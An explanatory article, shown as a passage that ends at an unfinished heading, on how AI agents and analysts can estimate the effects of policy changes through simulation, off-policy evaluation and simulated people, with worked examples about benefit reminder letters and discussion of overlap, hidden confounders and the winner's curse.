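# Can AI agents reliably test policy changes in simulation before acting for real?

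## What does it mean to test a policy change in simulation?

Testing a policy change in simulation means using a model to predict what a new rule would do before anyone applies it to real people. Statisticians and computer scientists both use "policy" to mean a rule for choosing which action to take in which situation. It may be a line of code in a recommendation system, the strategy of an AI agent, or a public measure such as a tax credit. The model may be a set of equations, an estimate from old records, or a group of software characters that respond as people might. Simulation is appealing because a bad rule can fail in the model without harming anyone.

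Engineers test bridges and aircraft in computer simulations, and insurers price their portfolios against thousands of simulated storms. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, can now stand in for people in a simulation because they produce plausible answers in ordinary words. AI agents, which use a language model to carry out long tasks by themselves, can now propose a change, run the test and act on the result.

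### A benefits office and its reminder letters

Suppose 10,000 people must renew their claims with a benefits office each month, and those who miss the deadline lose their payments. The budget covers 2,000 reminder letters. Under the current rule, the office sends them to claimants who renewed late the year before. An AI agent runs the mailing and has permission to change the rule. It proposes sending the letters to claimants who have moved house in the past year instead.

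The rule in force while the office collected its records is the logging policy, and the rule whose results the agent has to predict is the target policy. Here the logging policy is also the present one, but it would not be if the office had changed its rule since making the records. The policy value is the average outcome a policy would produce if the office used it, in this case the share of claimants who renew on time. The office can read the present policy's value, say 80 per cent, directly from its records. It cannot do this for the target policy because nobody has used it.

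When a claimant receives a letter and renews, no record shows whether she would have renewed without it. That missing outcome is a counterfactual, an outcome under an action that nobody took. The treatment effect of the letter is the difference between her outcomes with and without it. Nobody can observe both for one person, but the office could estimate the average effect for a group, most safely by choosing at random who gets a letter.

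The comparison of the two rules turns on these treatment effects. Suppose that 500 claimants both renewed late and moved house. They get a letter under either rule, so they add nothing to the difference. The switch takes letters away from 1,500 late renewers who stayed put and gives them to 1,500 movers who had renewed on time. If a letter raises on-time renewal by 10 percentage points among the late renewers and by 20 points among the movers, the office loses 150 renewals and gains 300. With V for policy value:

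V(target) − V(present) = (300 − 150) / 10,000 = 1.5 percentage points

The target policy would then have a value of 81.5 per cent. This calculation depends on the 10 and the 20, which the agent doesn't have, and doesn't use how often either group renews. A group can miss the deadline often and still ignore its letters, so an agent that targeted the people most likely to miss the deadline would waste letters on such a group.

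A simulator is one way to supply them. It is any model that predicts an outcome from a situation and an action. The office's simulator would take a claimant's circumstances and whether she gets a letter, and predict her chance of renewing on time. The agent runs all 10,000 claimants through it under each rule, then subtracts one average chance from the other.

### The loop from proposal to action

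An agent that tests before it acts goes round a loop:

1. It proposes a change, such as letters for movers.
2. It predicts the outcome under the proposed rule.
3. It compares that prediction with the value of the present policy.
4. It puts the change into force, runs a trial on some real claimants, or drops the idea.

The third step is easy to get wrong. If the simulator predicts 83 per cent for the target policy and the records show 80 per cent for the present one, the gap may exist only because the simulator's predictions are too high. Running both policies through the same simulator on the same claimants is better, because an error that raises both predictions equally cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

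The trial in the fourth step is usually an A/B test, in which the office assigns claimants at random to the old rule or the new one and measures what happens. In *PolicySim*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue against going straight to an A/B test on social media platforms, because it reveals that a policy is harmful only after it has affected real users, the feedback comes late, and some of the damage may be irreversible. They instead test policies on 1,000 simulated users, each a language model trained on data from X or Weibo. The policies decide which posts the system recommends and how widely each user's posts spread. A score measures how well a policy meets a goal, such as more exchange between users with opposing views. A contextual bandit, an algorithm that favours actions that have scored well in similar situations while still trying others, then revises the policy, and the simulation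 runs again.

In PolicySim, this loop is fully automatic. The algorithm goes from prediction back to proposal many times before a real user sees any change. In the government and company uses described below, a person reads the result and decides.

### Where the prediction comes from

The agent in the benefits office could get its prediction from three places. The most obvious is the office's own past records, which contain the outcomes of people who got letters and people who did not. Statistical methods can reweight these records or extrapolate from them to predict the effects of a rule that was never in force. In a large recent example, *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) used income tax records of all American adults from 1999 to 2025 to predict what people in job training programmes would have earned without the training, given their work histories,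 demographic details and places of residence. The estimated treatment effect is the gap between actual and predicted earnings, and the team had 37 randomised trials to check the method against. Those programmes had already run, whereas an agent with a new mailing rule has to predict the effects of a policy that has had no participants.

A simulator of the system is built from a description of how the office works, such as how long the post takes, how many recipients phone with questions and how many staff answer. It can cover conditions that have never occurred, such as a doubled mailing that jams the phone line. A simulator made up of many software individuals that follow rules and interact is called an agent-based model. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (Stanford HAI, 2025) notes that rules researchers specify by hand make results easy to interpret, but oversimplify human behaviour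 and limit the situations the model can handle.

Simulated people are meant to loosen that limit. Nobody has to write a rule for how claimants respond to reminder letters, because the agent can show a draft to simulated claimants and ask what they would do. The Stanford team recruited 1,052 Americans and interviewed each for two hours. To simulate a participant, the team gave a language model the full interview transcript and told it to answer as that person would. Simulated people are also a simulator, since they turn a situation and an action into a predicted outcome, but they deserve separate treatment because they rest on different evidence. A model of the telephone queue depends on facts about the office, while a simulated claimant depends on what a language model has learned about people from text, plus any personal data the designers add.

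Chetty and colleagues use "digital twin" to mean a statistical prediction from tax records, whereas the simulation companies use "twin" to mean a language model that plays a particular person. The companies also call each simulated person an "agent", which is different from the AI agent that makes the decision.

### Four claims that a test can support

Suppose the office has run its test. What may the agent conclude from it?

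The weakest conclusion a simulation can support is that a policy change could go wrong. One believable failure is enough to show this, such as a simulated claimant reading a draft letter as a notice that her payments have stopped. It hardly matters whether one real claimant in ten or one in ten thousand would make the same mistake, because an officer can look at the wording and judge whether it could be misread. But a test that finds no problems doesn't show that there are none.

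A stronger conclusion is that one option is better than another, such as that letter A gets more renewals than letter B. This requires the model to get relative performance right, but both letters may still do worse than the one the office sends now. To find out, the office needs the sign of the effect, which is whether renewals would go up or down compared with the present policy. (If the present policy is among the options ranked, the ranking already gives the sign.) The strongest conclusion includes the size of the effect, such as 1.5 percentage points. The office needs the size whenever it has to judge whether the benefit justifies the money or work involved. If keeping track of house moves takes up a clerk's whole week, that may be worthwhile for 150 extra renewals a month but not for 15.

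A simulator can succeed at one level and fail at the next. Suppose three new letters would lower on-time renewal by 1, 2 and 3 points, and the simulator is too optimistic by 4 points each time. It would predict gains of 3, 2 and 1 points, which ranks the letters correctly but gets the sign of every effect wrong. A simulator that doubled every effect would get the order and signs right but every size wrong. So a company that has shown only that its simulator ranks options correctly doesn't yet know whether the best option is better than changing nothing.

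*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a paper on language models in social simulation, argues that the methods cannot guarantee exact forecasts, such as those of elections, and that exploration is the more defensible use. It adds that exploratory findings should still hold when the prompts are reworded, and should lead to propositions that researchers can test outside the simulation with surveys or experiments.

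### Who tests this way in late 2026

Singapore's government technology agency expects the least from simulation, using it to raise questions about a draft announcement. *Before It Goes Public*, published by GovTech Singapore on 11 September 2026, describes Echo, an app in which a public officer pastes a draft and AI personas based on transcripts of real focus groups react to it. The team tried it on a Budget announcement that added 2 billion dollars over three years to a scheme that shares the cost of raising low wages. A small-business owner persona raised objections about costs, regulation and manpower. A "critical intellectual" persona asked what would change after the three years. Better wording might answer the business owner's objections, but the other persona's question is about the measure itself. GovTech Singapore describes the output as "hypotheses, not conclusions", and officers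 are supposed to take the questions to focus groups of real citizens.

Companies mostly want to know which of several options to pursue. The start-up Simile offers simulations of how customers, employees or whole populations respond to change. Its chief executive, Joon Sung Park, worked on the Stanford interviews, and the company says its clients include the drinks maker Suntory and the Brazilian bank Itaú. According to The New York Times' *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a client picks a population in a web interface and pays partly by the number of simulated people, which can run into the millions.

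The best-documented client is the American pharmacy and health company CVS. In February, CVS Health (2026) reported that its simulated customers are based on 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants, and that it uses them to test digital products before rollout and to study patients who are hard to reach. One project asked why people stop taking their medicines. According to CVS Health's *The Flight Simulator for Management*, researchers made the simulated patients weigh possible reasons against each other. Trust in the pharmacy and confidence that it handled medicines correctly ranked highest, ahead of convenience. The stated aim of simulating whole markets is to rank scenarios rather than produce a single answer, and live studies still decide high-stakes choices. The same document also makes the bolder claim that internal simulations have predicted the direction and relative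 size of new results.

Aaru, a competitor founded in March 2024, goes further up the scale. *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that its clients include Accenture, McDonald's and Bayer, and that the drinks company Spindrift launched a still tea after working with it. EY, a consulting firm and partner of Aaru, says the advertising group Interpublic uses the system to predict how audiences will respond before a campaign starts. Aaru's *How a simulation works* uses a grocery chain's own brand as its example. The client states the decision and what would count as success, describes three kinds of shopper, and writes the questions. The system then creates 10,000 simulated shoppers of each kind. One aim is to find the price at which fewer people would try the product. Where evidence from real interventions exists, Aaru compares predicted with observed changes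 in both direction and size.

Aaru also sells a version for governments, Seraph, for testing how citizens and institutions would respond to a policy initiative before its launch. Its listed uses include programme design and policy sequencing, which are close to the benefits office's case. Aaru's product for political campaigns, Dynamo, offers election forecasting, which the *Fluency Fallacy* paper considers out of reach.

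Simulated populations have become enormous. MatrAIx, an open-source project for testing chatbots, websites and apps on simulated users, advertises 8.3 billion personas. A single test can use far fewer than are available. *S²-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 21 November 2026), the paper on the household simulation from Hong Kong, presents 500 million synthetic Chinese households, each with 36 coded attributes such as income, debts and education. Its largest experiment used 12 million of them.

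That experiment ran the same population under two conditions. Each household could put off a large purchase, or borrow half or all of the price at 5 per cent interest over 24 months. The purchase price and the approved credit limit were both 20,000 yuan in one condition and both 30,000 yuan in the other. A decision model trained on survey answers made each household's choice, and a separate ledger calculated the next twelve months of income, spending and repayments. The system therefore combines two of the sources described above, simulated people and fixed accounting rules.

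Li and colleagues report that, with the higher goal and limit, average spending over the year rose by 2,887 yuan per household, closing debt rose by 2,072 and closing cash fell by 929. The extra debt plus the cash drawn down, less 114 yuan of additional interest, equals the extra spending. These amounts would balance whatever the households had chosen, so the balance is no evidence that real families would choose the same way. The effect also differed sharply by age. Households whose decision maker was between 25 and 34 spent 9,162 yuan more, while all 2.4 million households with a decision maker of 65 or over put off the purchase in both conditions.

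These figures don't show the effect of a higher credit limit by itself, because the purchase price rose with the limit. They also don't show whether the change is good. The share of households that defaulted within the year rose by 1.7 percentage points, or about 200,000 of the 12 million. A retailer who counts sales and a regulator who counts defaults would reach opposite judgments of this policy, so somebody has to choose which outcome to measure before an agent can compare policies.

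## What can past records say about a policy nobody has tried?

Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a new policy from records made under an old one. An agent with access to the records can do this in seconds for any policy it thinks of. The estimate is reliable when the old policy sometimes took the actions the new one would take, and the records include the factors that determined when it did.

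### Three estimates from the same records

Suppose the benefits office invites 1,000 claimants to an interview and sends a reminder letter to 20 per cent of them, chosen at random. Of the 200 who get the letter, 120 (60 per cent) attend. Of the other 800, 400 (50 per cent) attend. In total, 520 of the 1,000 attend, so the logging policy has a value of 52 per cent. The agent wants to know the value of sending the letter to everyone.

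Inverse probability weighting uses only the cases in which the office happened to do what the target policy would do, and counts a case more heavily the less likely it was to happen. The propensity is the probability with which the logging policy chose a given action in a given case. For record i, let x be the claimant's situation, a the action and r the outcome (1 for attending, 0 for missing the interview). If π is the probability of that action under the target policy and μ is the propensity, then:

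w_i = π(a_i | x_i) / μ(a_i | x_i)

V(weighted) = (1/n) Σ w_i r_i

When the target policy is to send everyone a letter, each recipient has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5 and everyone else has a weight of 0. The estimate is 120 × 5 / 1,000, or 60 per cent. Each recipient can represent herself and four claimants who got no letter because the office chose recipients at random. The propensity may differ from case to case. If the office had sent letters to 40 per cent of late renewers and 10 per cent of the rest, the recipients' weights would be 2.5 and 10.

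The direct method fits a model q(x, a) that predicts the outcome of each action in each situation, then averages its predictions for the actions the target policy would take:

V(direct) = (1/n) Σ q(x_i, π)

An estimate taken from the agent's model needs no propensities, but any error in the model's prediction becomes an error in the estimate. If the model predicts that 70 per cent of claimants would attend after a letter, the estimate is 70 per cent. If the model has the wrong form, extra records don't correct the error.

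The doubly robust estimate starts from the model and uses weighted records to correct it:

V(doubly robust) = (1/n) Σ [ q(x_i, π) + w_i (r_i − q(x_i, a_i)) ]

The model predicts 140 attendances among the 200 recipients, but the records show 120. Multiplying the shortfall of 20 by the weight of 5 and dividing by 1,000 gives 10 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 70 back to 60 per cent. The method is called doubly robust because only one of the propensities and the model has to be right. The table shows the estimated attendance, in per cent, when the agent gets one or both of them wrong.

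| What the agent uses | Weighting | Direct | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right propensity (20%), right model (60%) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Right propensity, wrong model (70%) | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong propensity (25%), right model | 48 | 60 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 48 | 70 | 62 |

The correction also reduces noise. With 1,000 records, the typical chance error is about 5.1 percentage points for weighting and 3.5 for the doubly robust estimate, even with the bad model.

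An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) simulated 500 families over 16 periods of home visits, where the total reward could not exceed 16. When the propensities were wrong but the model was right, the doubly robust estimate had no detectable bias, but its typical error was 6.4, compared with 0.8 when both were right. Weighting alone, with the same wrong propensities, overestimated the value by 79 on average.

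An average can also hide the fact that a policy leaves a few people much worse off. In *Doubly-Robust Estimation of Counterfactual Policy Mean Embeddings*, Zenati, Bozkurt and Gretton (2025) therefore estimate the whole distribution of outcomes under the target policy. At the best convergence rates they prove, halving the error takes 16 times as many records with a model alone, and four times as many with the doubly robust correction.

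All these methods estimate the value of a policy chosen in advance. An agent that scores many policies on the same records and keeps the highest-scoring one introduces another kind of error. This problem also arises when matching refugees to places to live.

### Long plans use up the records

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted one:

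effective sample size = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

In the letter example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (200 × 25) = 200, because the other 800 records add nothing to the weighted estimate. Uneven weights reduce it further. If 99 records have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about four, because one person's record has about half of the total weight.

If the agent manages each claim for ten months and decides every month whether to phone or write, each record is a history of ten decisions, and its weight is the product of ten ratios. If the office chose between the two actions at random, the probability that a history matches a fixed ten-step plan is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. About ten of 10,000 records would be usable, each with a weight of 1,024. For a twenty-step plan, the probability falls to about one in a million, and 10,000 records will almost certainly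 contain no match.

Rawat illustrates this with an operator who decides at random whether to keep or replace an engine. Only one of the twelve recorded histories, each four decisions long, followed the target policy throughout. That history had a weight of 16 and alone determined the estimate, which was 2.97 when the true value was 2.05. When histories were ten decisions long, 21 of 40 simulated logs contained none that followed the policy throughout.

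One improvement is to weight each month's outcome only by the decisions up to that month, since later decisions cannot have affected it. That brought the engine estimate to 1.84. The doubly robust estimate was 1.69, further from the truth, and the model alone gave 2.07. With so few matching histories, the doubly robust correction can add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias.

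The agent can reduce variance much further by weighting situations instead of whole histories. In Rawat's home-visiting simulation, the variance of the history weights at 64 steps was 5.8 billion, while the variance of the situation weights was about 6. Weighting situations works only if the description of each situation includes everything about the past that matters. If a file omits nine letters that a claimant ignored, the agent may treat that claimant like someone who received none.

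The problem may also not show up in the observed weights. Rawat estimated the variance of the history weights from 100,000 simulated histories and got a lower figure for 64 steps than for 32. The true figure was about 80,000 times higher. Histories with enormous weights were so rare that none appeared in the sample. An effective sample size calculated from the same histories would have been far too high.

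### Actions the old policy never took

Weighting requires overlap, which means that every action the target policy would take must have had some chance of occurring in the records. The agent's plan to send reminders to movers instead of late renewers doesn't meet this requirement, because it would send letters to 1,500 people who have never received one and stop sending them to 1,500 people who always have.

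The records therefore don't show what 3,000 of the 10,000 claimants would do under the new rule. If none of them renewed, the policy value would be 30 percentage points lower than if all of them did. The value of the present policy always lies between these two extremes, so the records cannot show whether the change would help or harm. The hoped-for gain is 1.5 points, and an agent that reports 81.5 per cent has taken that gain from a model's assumptions. If the office had randomized a small part of the mailing, its records could have been used to estimate the effect of the change.

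The formula can still produce an estimate when overlap is missing. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 interview claimants are under 25, and the office never sends letters to people of that age. The other 900 still get letters at random and respond as before. The weighted estimate for writing to everyone drops to 54 per cent, because the formula in effect counts all 100 young claimants as absent. A common variant, self-normalised weighting, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. It gives 60 per cent, which in effect assumes that young claimants would respond like everyone else. Neither figure is based on evidence of how young claimants respond to letters.

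### Filling the gaps with generated data

Where overlap is thin rather than absent, an agent may be tempted to add artificial records from a model. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, show how to do this without losing track of the uncertainty. Their method for a policy's average value has the same structure as the doubly robust estimate:

1. Train a generative model on half of the real records.
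2. Use it to simulate the target policy, and average the results.
3. In the other half of the records, weight the real outcomes towards the target policy and subtract what the model generates from the same starting points.
4. Add the average difference to the simulated result.
5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two answers.

The spread of the differences gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. The team tested the method on simulations of stock control, sepsis treatment and a running robot, and on hospital records of potassium treatment. The intervals contained the reference value in 96 to 98 per cent of runs. Intervals from a second method, for people who start in one particular condition, contained it in 92 to 98 per cent.

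In the stock-control simulation, where the true value was −429, simply adding the generated records to the real ones gave a narrow but wrong interval, from −808 to −754. The corrected method's interval, from −2,106 to −188, contained the true value but was so wide that it was almost useless for choosing between similar policies. It was also hardly narrower than the interval from real records alone (a width of 1,918 against 1,930). In the sepsis simulation the width fell from 1.58 to 1.19, and in the hospital records it didn't fall at all. Mandyam and colleagues found that generated data helped when outcomes varied by chance and the generative model was good. The hospital test has a further weakness, because its reference value came from patients whom doctors had chosen for higher doses, and those patients may have differed from the rest.

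Another way to fill a gap is to have an expert or a language model estimate what would have happened, as when a doctor judges how a patient would have done on the other drug. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which of these counterfactual labels are worth paying for. They use the labels only in the model part of the doubly robust estimate, not in the correction. As a result, wrong labels can make the estimate noisier but cannot bias it, provided the propensities are known and there is overlap.

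How many labels to collect depends on how accurate they are. For example, suppose a group of claimants includes ten letter recipients with real outcomes, and the attendance rate is 60 per cent. An expert's labels run 20 percentage points too high on average but are otherwise no noisier than real outcomes. By Xiang and colleagues' formula, the first four labels improve the estimate because they reduce chance error more than the expert's optimism adds error. After that, each extra label makes the estimate less accurate. With fifteen labels it is no better than with none, and with more it is worse.

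The method for choosing labels reduced mean squared error by 20.58 per cent in an artificial clinical problem and by 10.77 per cent in an education problem built from 6.1 million student interactions. With the quality of each source estimated from a small pilot, the reductions were 19.13 and 8.47 per cent. The education labels came from three small language models that predicted how long a student would take to respond. No human expert supplied any labels, so the case for paying doctors or teachers to label data still rests on theory.

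### Propensities that nobody recorded

Many organisations record the action and the outcome but not the probability of choosing that action. An analyst then has to estimate these probabilities, called propensities, by fitting another model to the records. Small errors in the estimates matter when they multiply over many steps. Mandyam and colleagues tested this in the stock-control simulation, where the logging policy chose among eleven order sizes with equal probability, about 9.1 per cent each, at each of 20 steps. They gave their methods propensities that were too high for five of the actions and too low for another five. With an error of 2 percentage points, intervals meant to contain the truth in 95 per cent of runs did so in only 82 to 84 per cent. With an error of 3 points, the figures were 72 and 80 per cent.

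Language-model agents have this problem too. Ozolcer and Bae found it with a health coach they had put on the web (*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, 2025). Seven students talked to it about data from their wearable devices and rated 280 of its 350 replies. At each turn, the coach could search the web, run code, send an email or use no tool, and it could answer briefly or in detail. Ozolcer and Bae used the logs to compare four policies: never use a tool, always use one, follow simple rules, or follow the same rules adjusted for the user's health literacy.

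Always using a tool had the highest combined score, 0.304 (95 per cent interval 0.001 to 0.524). Never using one scored 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198). The intervals overlap, and the order depends on how the score combines its parts. The study also reports two parts separately, user satisfaction and an objective score for tool results and engagement, and never using a tool did better on both. Always using a tool leads in the combined score because that score gives tool results more weight for users with high health literacy.

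The averages also combine very different estimates for different users. For people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations compared with never using one. For people with high literacy and low confidence, it raised estimated satisfaction by 0.5. But the seven students were divided among four groups, so either figure could be based on only one or two people.

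Ozolcer and Bae publish several checks on their estimates. Their reconstructed probabilities were off by an average of about 5 percentage points for the choice of style and about 16 for the choice of tool, which is where the four policies differ. They also capped weights at 50, and at most 0.29 per cent of the weights reached the cap. A low capping rate doesn't show that there is enough evidence, though. After the fifteenth turn, the coach used a tool in only 26 per cent of replies, so the weighting for "always use a tool" ignores about three quarters of the records from that stage. An effective sample size would have shown this, but they didn't publish one.

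The study acknowledges that its sample is small and narrow and that its propensities are reconstructions that may bias the results. Its method also treats each turn as a separate decision, so it makes no claim about how a policy would perform over a whole conversation. The logs are good enough to suggest which users heavy tool use might harm, but not to justify switching policies.

Software that chooses actions can record the probability of each choice as it makes it. HeartSteps, a trial of a walking app that Rawat describes, set the probability itself, sending activity suggestions with a probability of 0.6 at up to five moments a day for 42 days. The analysis covered 37 people and compared policies on the logarithm of steps taken in the next half hour. Sending suggestions only at home or at work scored 0.193 higher than sending none, or roughly 55 extra steps. The 95 per cent interval for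 the difference ran from −0.016 to 0.402, so even with known probabilities the trial could not rule out that the suggestions had no effect.

### Hidden causes, and answers that are ranges

Weights cannot correct for a hidden confounder, which is an unrecorded cause that affects both the choice of action and the outcome. For example, an officer might send letters to claimants who sounded confused on the phone. If confused claimants miss more interviews, the letters will look useless or even harmful.

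In Rawat's worked example, half of the engines have a poor grade, which raises the probability of wear in the next period from 30 to 70 per cent. The operator can see the grade but doesn't record it, and keeps 75 per cent of the poor engines but only 25 per cent of the good ones. Three quarters of the kept engines are therefore poor, and the recorded rate of wear among kept engines is 60 per cent. If the operator kept every engine at this stage, the rate would be only 50 per cent. Using the recorded rate instead lowers the estimated policy value from 5.34 to 4.74. Rawat repeated the analysis on 20 simulated logs of 2,000 histories each, and the error stayed at about 0.60. When the records included the grade, the error fell to 0.01.

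If the hidden cause cannot be measured, the agent can use sensitivity analysis to report a range instead of a single number. This method starts with a limit on how strongly the hidden cause could have influenced the choice of action. Suppose an officer picked the 200 letter recipients, and what she knew could at most have doubled or halved a claimant's odds of getting a letter. The average odds were 1 to 4, so the true odds for any claimant lie between 1 to 8 and 1 to 2. Each recipient's weight can then be anything from 3 to 9 instead of exactly 5, but the weights must still add up to 1,000 because the recipients represent all the claimants.

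The worst case gives a weight of 3 to each of the 120 recipients who attended and 8 to each of the 80 who didn't. Attendance under "send to all" would then be 120 × 3 / 1,000, or 36 per cent. The best case gives a weight of 6.33 to each recipient who attended and 3 to each who didn't, which makes attendance 76 per cent. The present policy's 52 per cent is within this range, so sending to all could lower attendance. If the officer's knowledge could shift the odds by a factor of at most 1.25, the worst case would be 52 per cent. The case for writing to everyone depends on whether her knowledge shifted the odds by less than that, which someone who knows the office may be able to judge.

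According to Rawat, these ranges grow exponentially with the number of decisions if a hidden cause may act at every one. In applications to intensive care and to a trial for autistic children, the comparison between policies could still hold at a factor above 5 when a hidden cause might affect only one decision, but a factor of about 1.5 was enough to make the range uninformative when it might affect every decision.

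Even when there is no hidden cause, past records may give only a range of answers to a question about one person. Suppose a claimant got no letter and missed her interview, and we want to know whether she would have come if the office had sent one. In the random mailing, 60 per cent of people attended with a letter and 50 per cent without. If letters never put anyone off, they bring in 10 of every 50 absentees, so her chance of coming with a letter would have been 20 per cent. But the same figures would result if letters brought in all 50 absentees and put off 40 of the 50 people who would otherwise have come. Her chance would then have been 100 per cent. No amount of data on average attendance can show which account is right.

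*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) addresses this ambiguity in long chains of decisions. A Markov decision process is a chain in which the next situation depends only on the present situation and action. Its probabilities are usually estimated from limited data, so each is known only to within an interval. Lally and colleagues derive formulas for the lowest and highest counterfactual probability of each step, across all the probabilities in those intervals and all the causal accounts that fit them. An algorithm then looks for the fewest changes to the actions taken that would have led to a good enough result even in the worst case.

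Sepsis treatment illustrates why a range of estimates is needed instead of a single one. A model's best estimate may imply that a different dose at one moment would have prevented a bad outcome, while other models that fit the same data imply that the patient would have deteriorated anyway. The ranges depend on two assumptions that rule out implausible counterfactuals, such as an outcome becoming less likely because it was the one that occurred. Without these assumptions, the ranges are often so wide that they exclude almost nothing, and the uncertainty compounds with each step.

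### People who affect one another

All the estimates so far assume that each person's outcome depends only on what the office did to that person. Zenati and colleagues list this "no interference" condition alongside overlap and the absence of hidden causes. It can fail even when the office assigns letters at random and records every propensity. Suppose one recipient in five phones to change the appointment, and the office can handle 60 such calls. The 200 letters in the records led to 40 calls, and everyone got through. Sending 1,000 letters would lead to 200 calls, so 140 people might fail to get a new time and miss their interviews.

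The weighted estimate would still be 60 per cent. More records of the same kind would make it more precise but not more accurate, because they would all come from mailings in which only one in five claimants got a letter. To learn what a full mailing does, the office would need records from branches or months in which everyone got a letter, or a model of the telephone queue.

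## Why does the policy that looks best in a model disappoint?

An agent that scores many policies and keeps the one with the highest score tends to overestimate that policy, a problem known as the winner's curse. A policy can come first because it is good or because the error in its estimate favours it, and such errors matter more as the agent compares more policies.

### Selection from noise

Suppose the benefits agent drafts new versions of the reminder letter and tries each one on 400 simulated claimants. In truth the wording makes no difference, and 80 per cent renew on time whichever version they read. With 400 people per trial, each score has a typical chance error (a standard deviation, s) of 2 percentage points. About two thirds of the versions will score between 78 and 82 per cent, but the best one will score higher:

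| Versions tried | Expected lead of the best one | Its apparent renewal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 s | 83.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 s | 85.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 s | 86.5 |

The table assumes the errors are independent. A thousand small rewrites of one letter would share much of their error, so the lead would be smaller.

The usual 95 per cent confidence interval does not correct for choosing the letter with the best score, because the formula is valid only if the agent picked the letter before seeing its score. For the best of 1,000 versions, the interval runs from about 82.6 to 90.4 per cent, entirely above the true figure of 80. An agent can draft and simulate a thousand letters with little effort, while a team that has to write and post every letter might compare five, so the agent's best result will look more impressive even if its ideas are no better.

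Searching many versions can still be worthwhile. Suppose their true effects do differ, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The version that looks best out of 1,000 would then show an apparent gain of about 7.2 points but have a true gain of about 1.4. The office would be right to adopt that letter, but it should budget for the smaller gain.

If the errors are pure chance, the agent can correct the forecast by testing the winner again on new simulated claimants, because the second score is not biased upward. It can also reduce the noise by simulating more claimants. With 40,000 per letter, s falls to 0.2 points and the best of 1,000 useless letters leads by only 0.65 points.

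But a simulator also makes errors that more runs don't reduce. For example, the language model behind the simulated claimants may respond too strongly to a friendly tone, and it will do the same when simulating another 40,000 claimants. If such errors typically move a letter's score by 2 points, the best of 1,000 letters that have no real effect will again appear to gain about 6.5 points, and a second run of the simulation will produce about the same result.

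### An error that more data doesn't remove

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how bad this second kind of error can get. Their simplest example is a treatment with a dose between 0 and 1. Let the outcome rise in a straight line from 0 at dose 0 to 100 at dose 0.99, then fall steeply to 0 at dose 1. The analyst has ideal records: an unlimited number of them, with doses chosen at random and outcomes measured without noise. The only flaw is in the model, which assumes that the outcome is proportional to the dose. Least squares, the standard way of fitting a line, gives the slope:

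slope = average(dose × outcome) / average(dose²) = 33.17 / 0.3333 = 99.5

This model is excellent by ordinary standards. Its error is at most 1.5 points for every dose up to 0.99, its typical error over all the records is about 5.8, and it accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in outcomes. An agent looking for the best dose will choose 1, where the line is highest. The model predicts an outcome of 99.5 at that dose, but the patient gets 0. Random dosing produced an average of 50, so the agent would report a gain of 49.5 points when it had actually caused a loss of 50.

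The model is misspecified. Its large errors lie in a region that holds only 1 per cent of the records, so they hardly affect its accuracy score, but the dose with the highest prediction is in that region. More records would not change the fitted line. Choosing the dose with one half of the records and evaluating it with a model fitted to the other half would not change it either, because both halves give the same line.

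The error would have been visible in the actual outcomes near the recommended dose. Among 10,000 records, about 50 have a dose above 0.995, and their average outcome is 25. Among 200 records, only about one would have a dose that high.

Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that an outcome is unlikely to collapse over the last hundredth of the range in practice. Their example needs such a collapse because the policy controls only one variable. When a policy chooses an action for each person based on many characteristics, the model can be wrong in far more places, and smaller errors are enough to make the chosen policy disappoint. Suppose letters and phone calls work equally well for everyone, but a model's predictions for claimants under 40 are 4 points too high for letters and 4 points too low for calls, with the reverse for older claimants. If the old policy chose between the two at random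 and the age groups are equally large, the model's average error over the records is zero. A policy that follows the higher prediction sends letters to younger claimants and phones older ones, so every prediction it relies on is 4 points too high.

In general, write R(x, a) for the model's prediction minus the true average outcome in situation x under action a. Then:

expected model estimate = true policy value + average of R over the actions the new policy takes

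Tests of accuracy measure R over the actions the old policy took. They can't show how large it is where the new policy goes.

A model flexible enough to fit the cliff needs regularisation, which holds its estimates back so that they don't fit noise. Bastani and colleagues show that regularisation can produce the same result even when the model has the right form. In their second example, refugees go to town A or town B. Each refugee has a characteristic x, such as work experience relative to the average, and the outcome is b times x in either town, so moving people around achieves nothing. Nearly all past refugees went to B, so it is very hard to tell from the records whether x has the same effect everywhere or an effect only in B.

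Ridge regression, a method that penalises the squares of the coefficients, divides the effect equally between the two, because two coefficients of b/2 incur a smaller penalty than one of b. Its predictions are right for B, where the halves add up to bx, but for A it predicts only bx/2. When x is negative, bx/2 is higher than bx, so town A looks better for everyone with below-average experience. The policy sends them there, for a predicted average gain of b/(2√(2π)), or about 0.2b. If b is 10 percentage points, this false gain is about 2 points. Enough records from A would remove the error, whereas no number of records would correct the one in the dose example. But a second sample of the same size would reproduce the gain almost exactly, so an agent that checks whether its result is stable would conclude that it is.

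### Gains where none were possible

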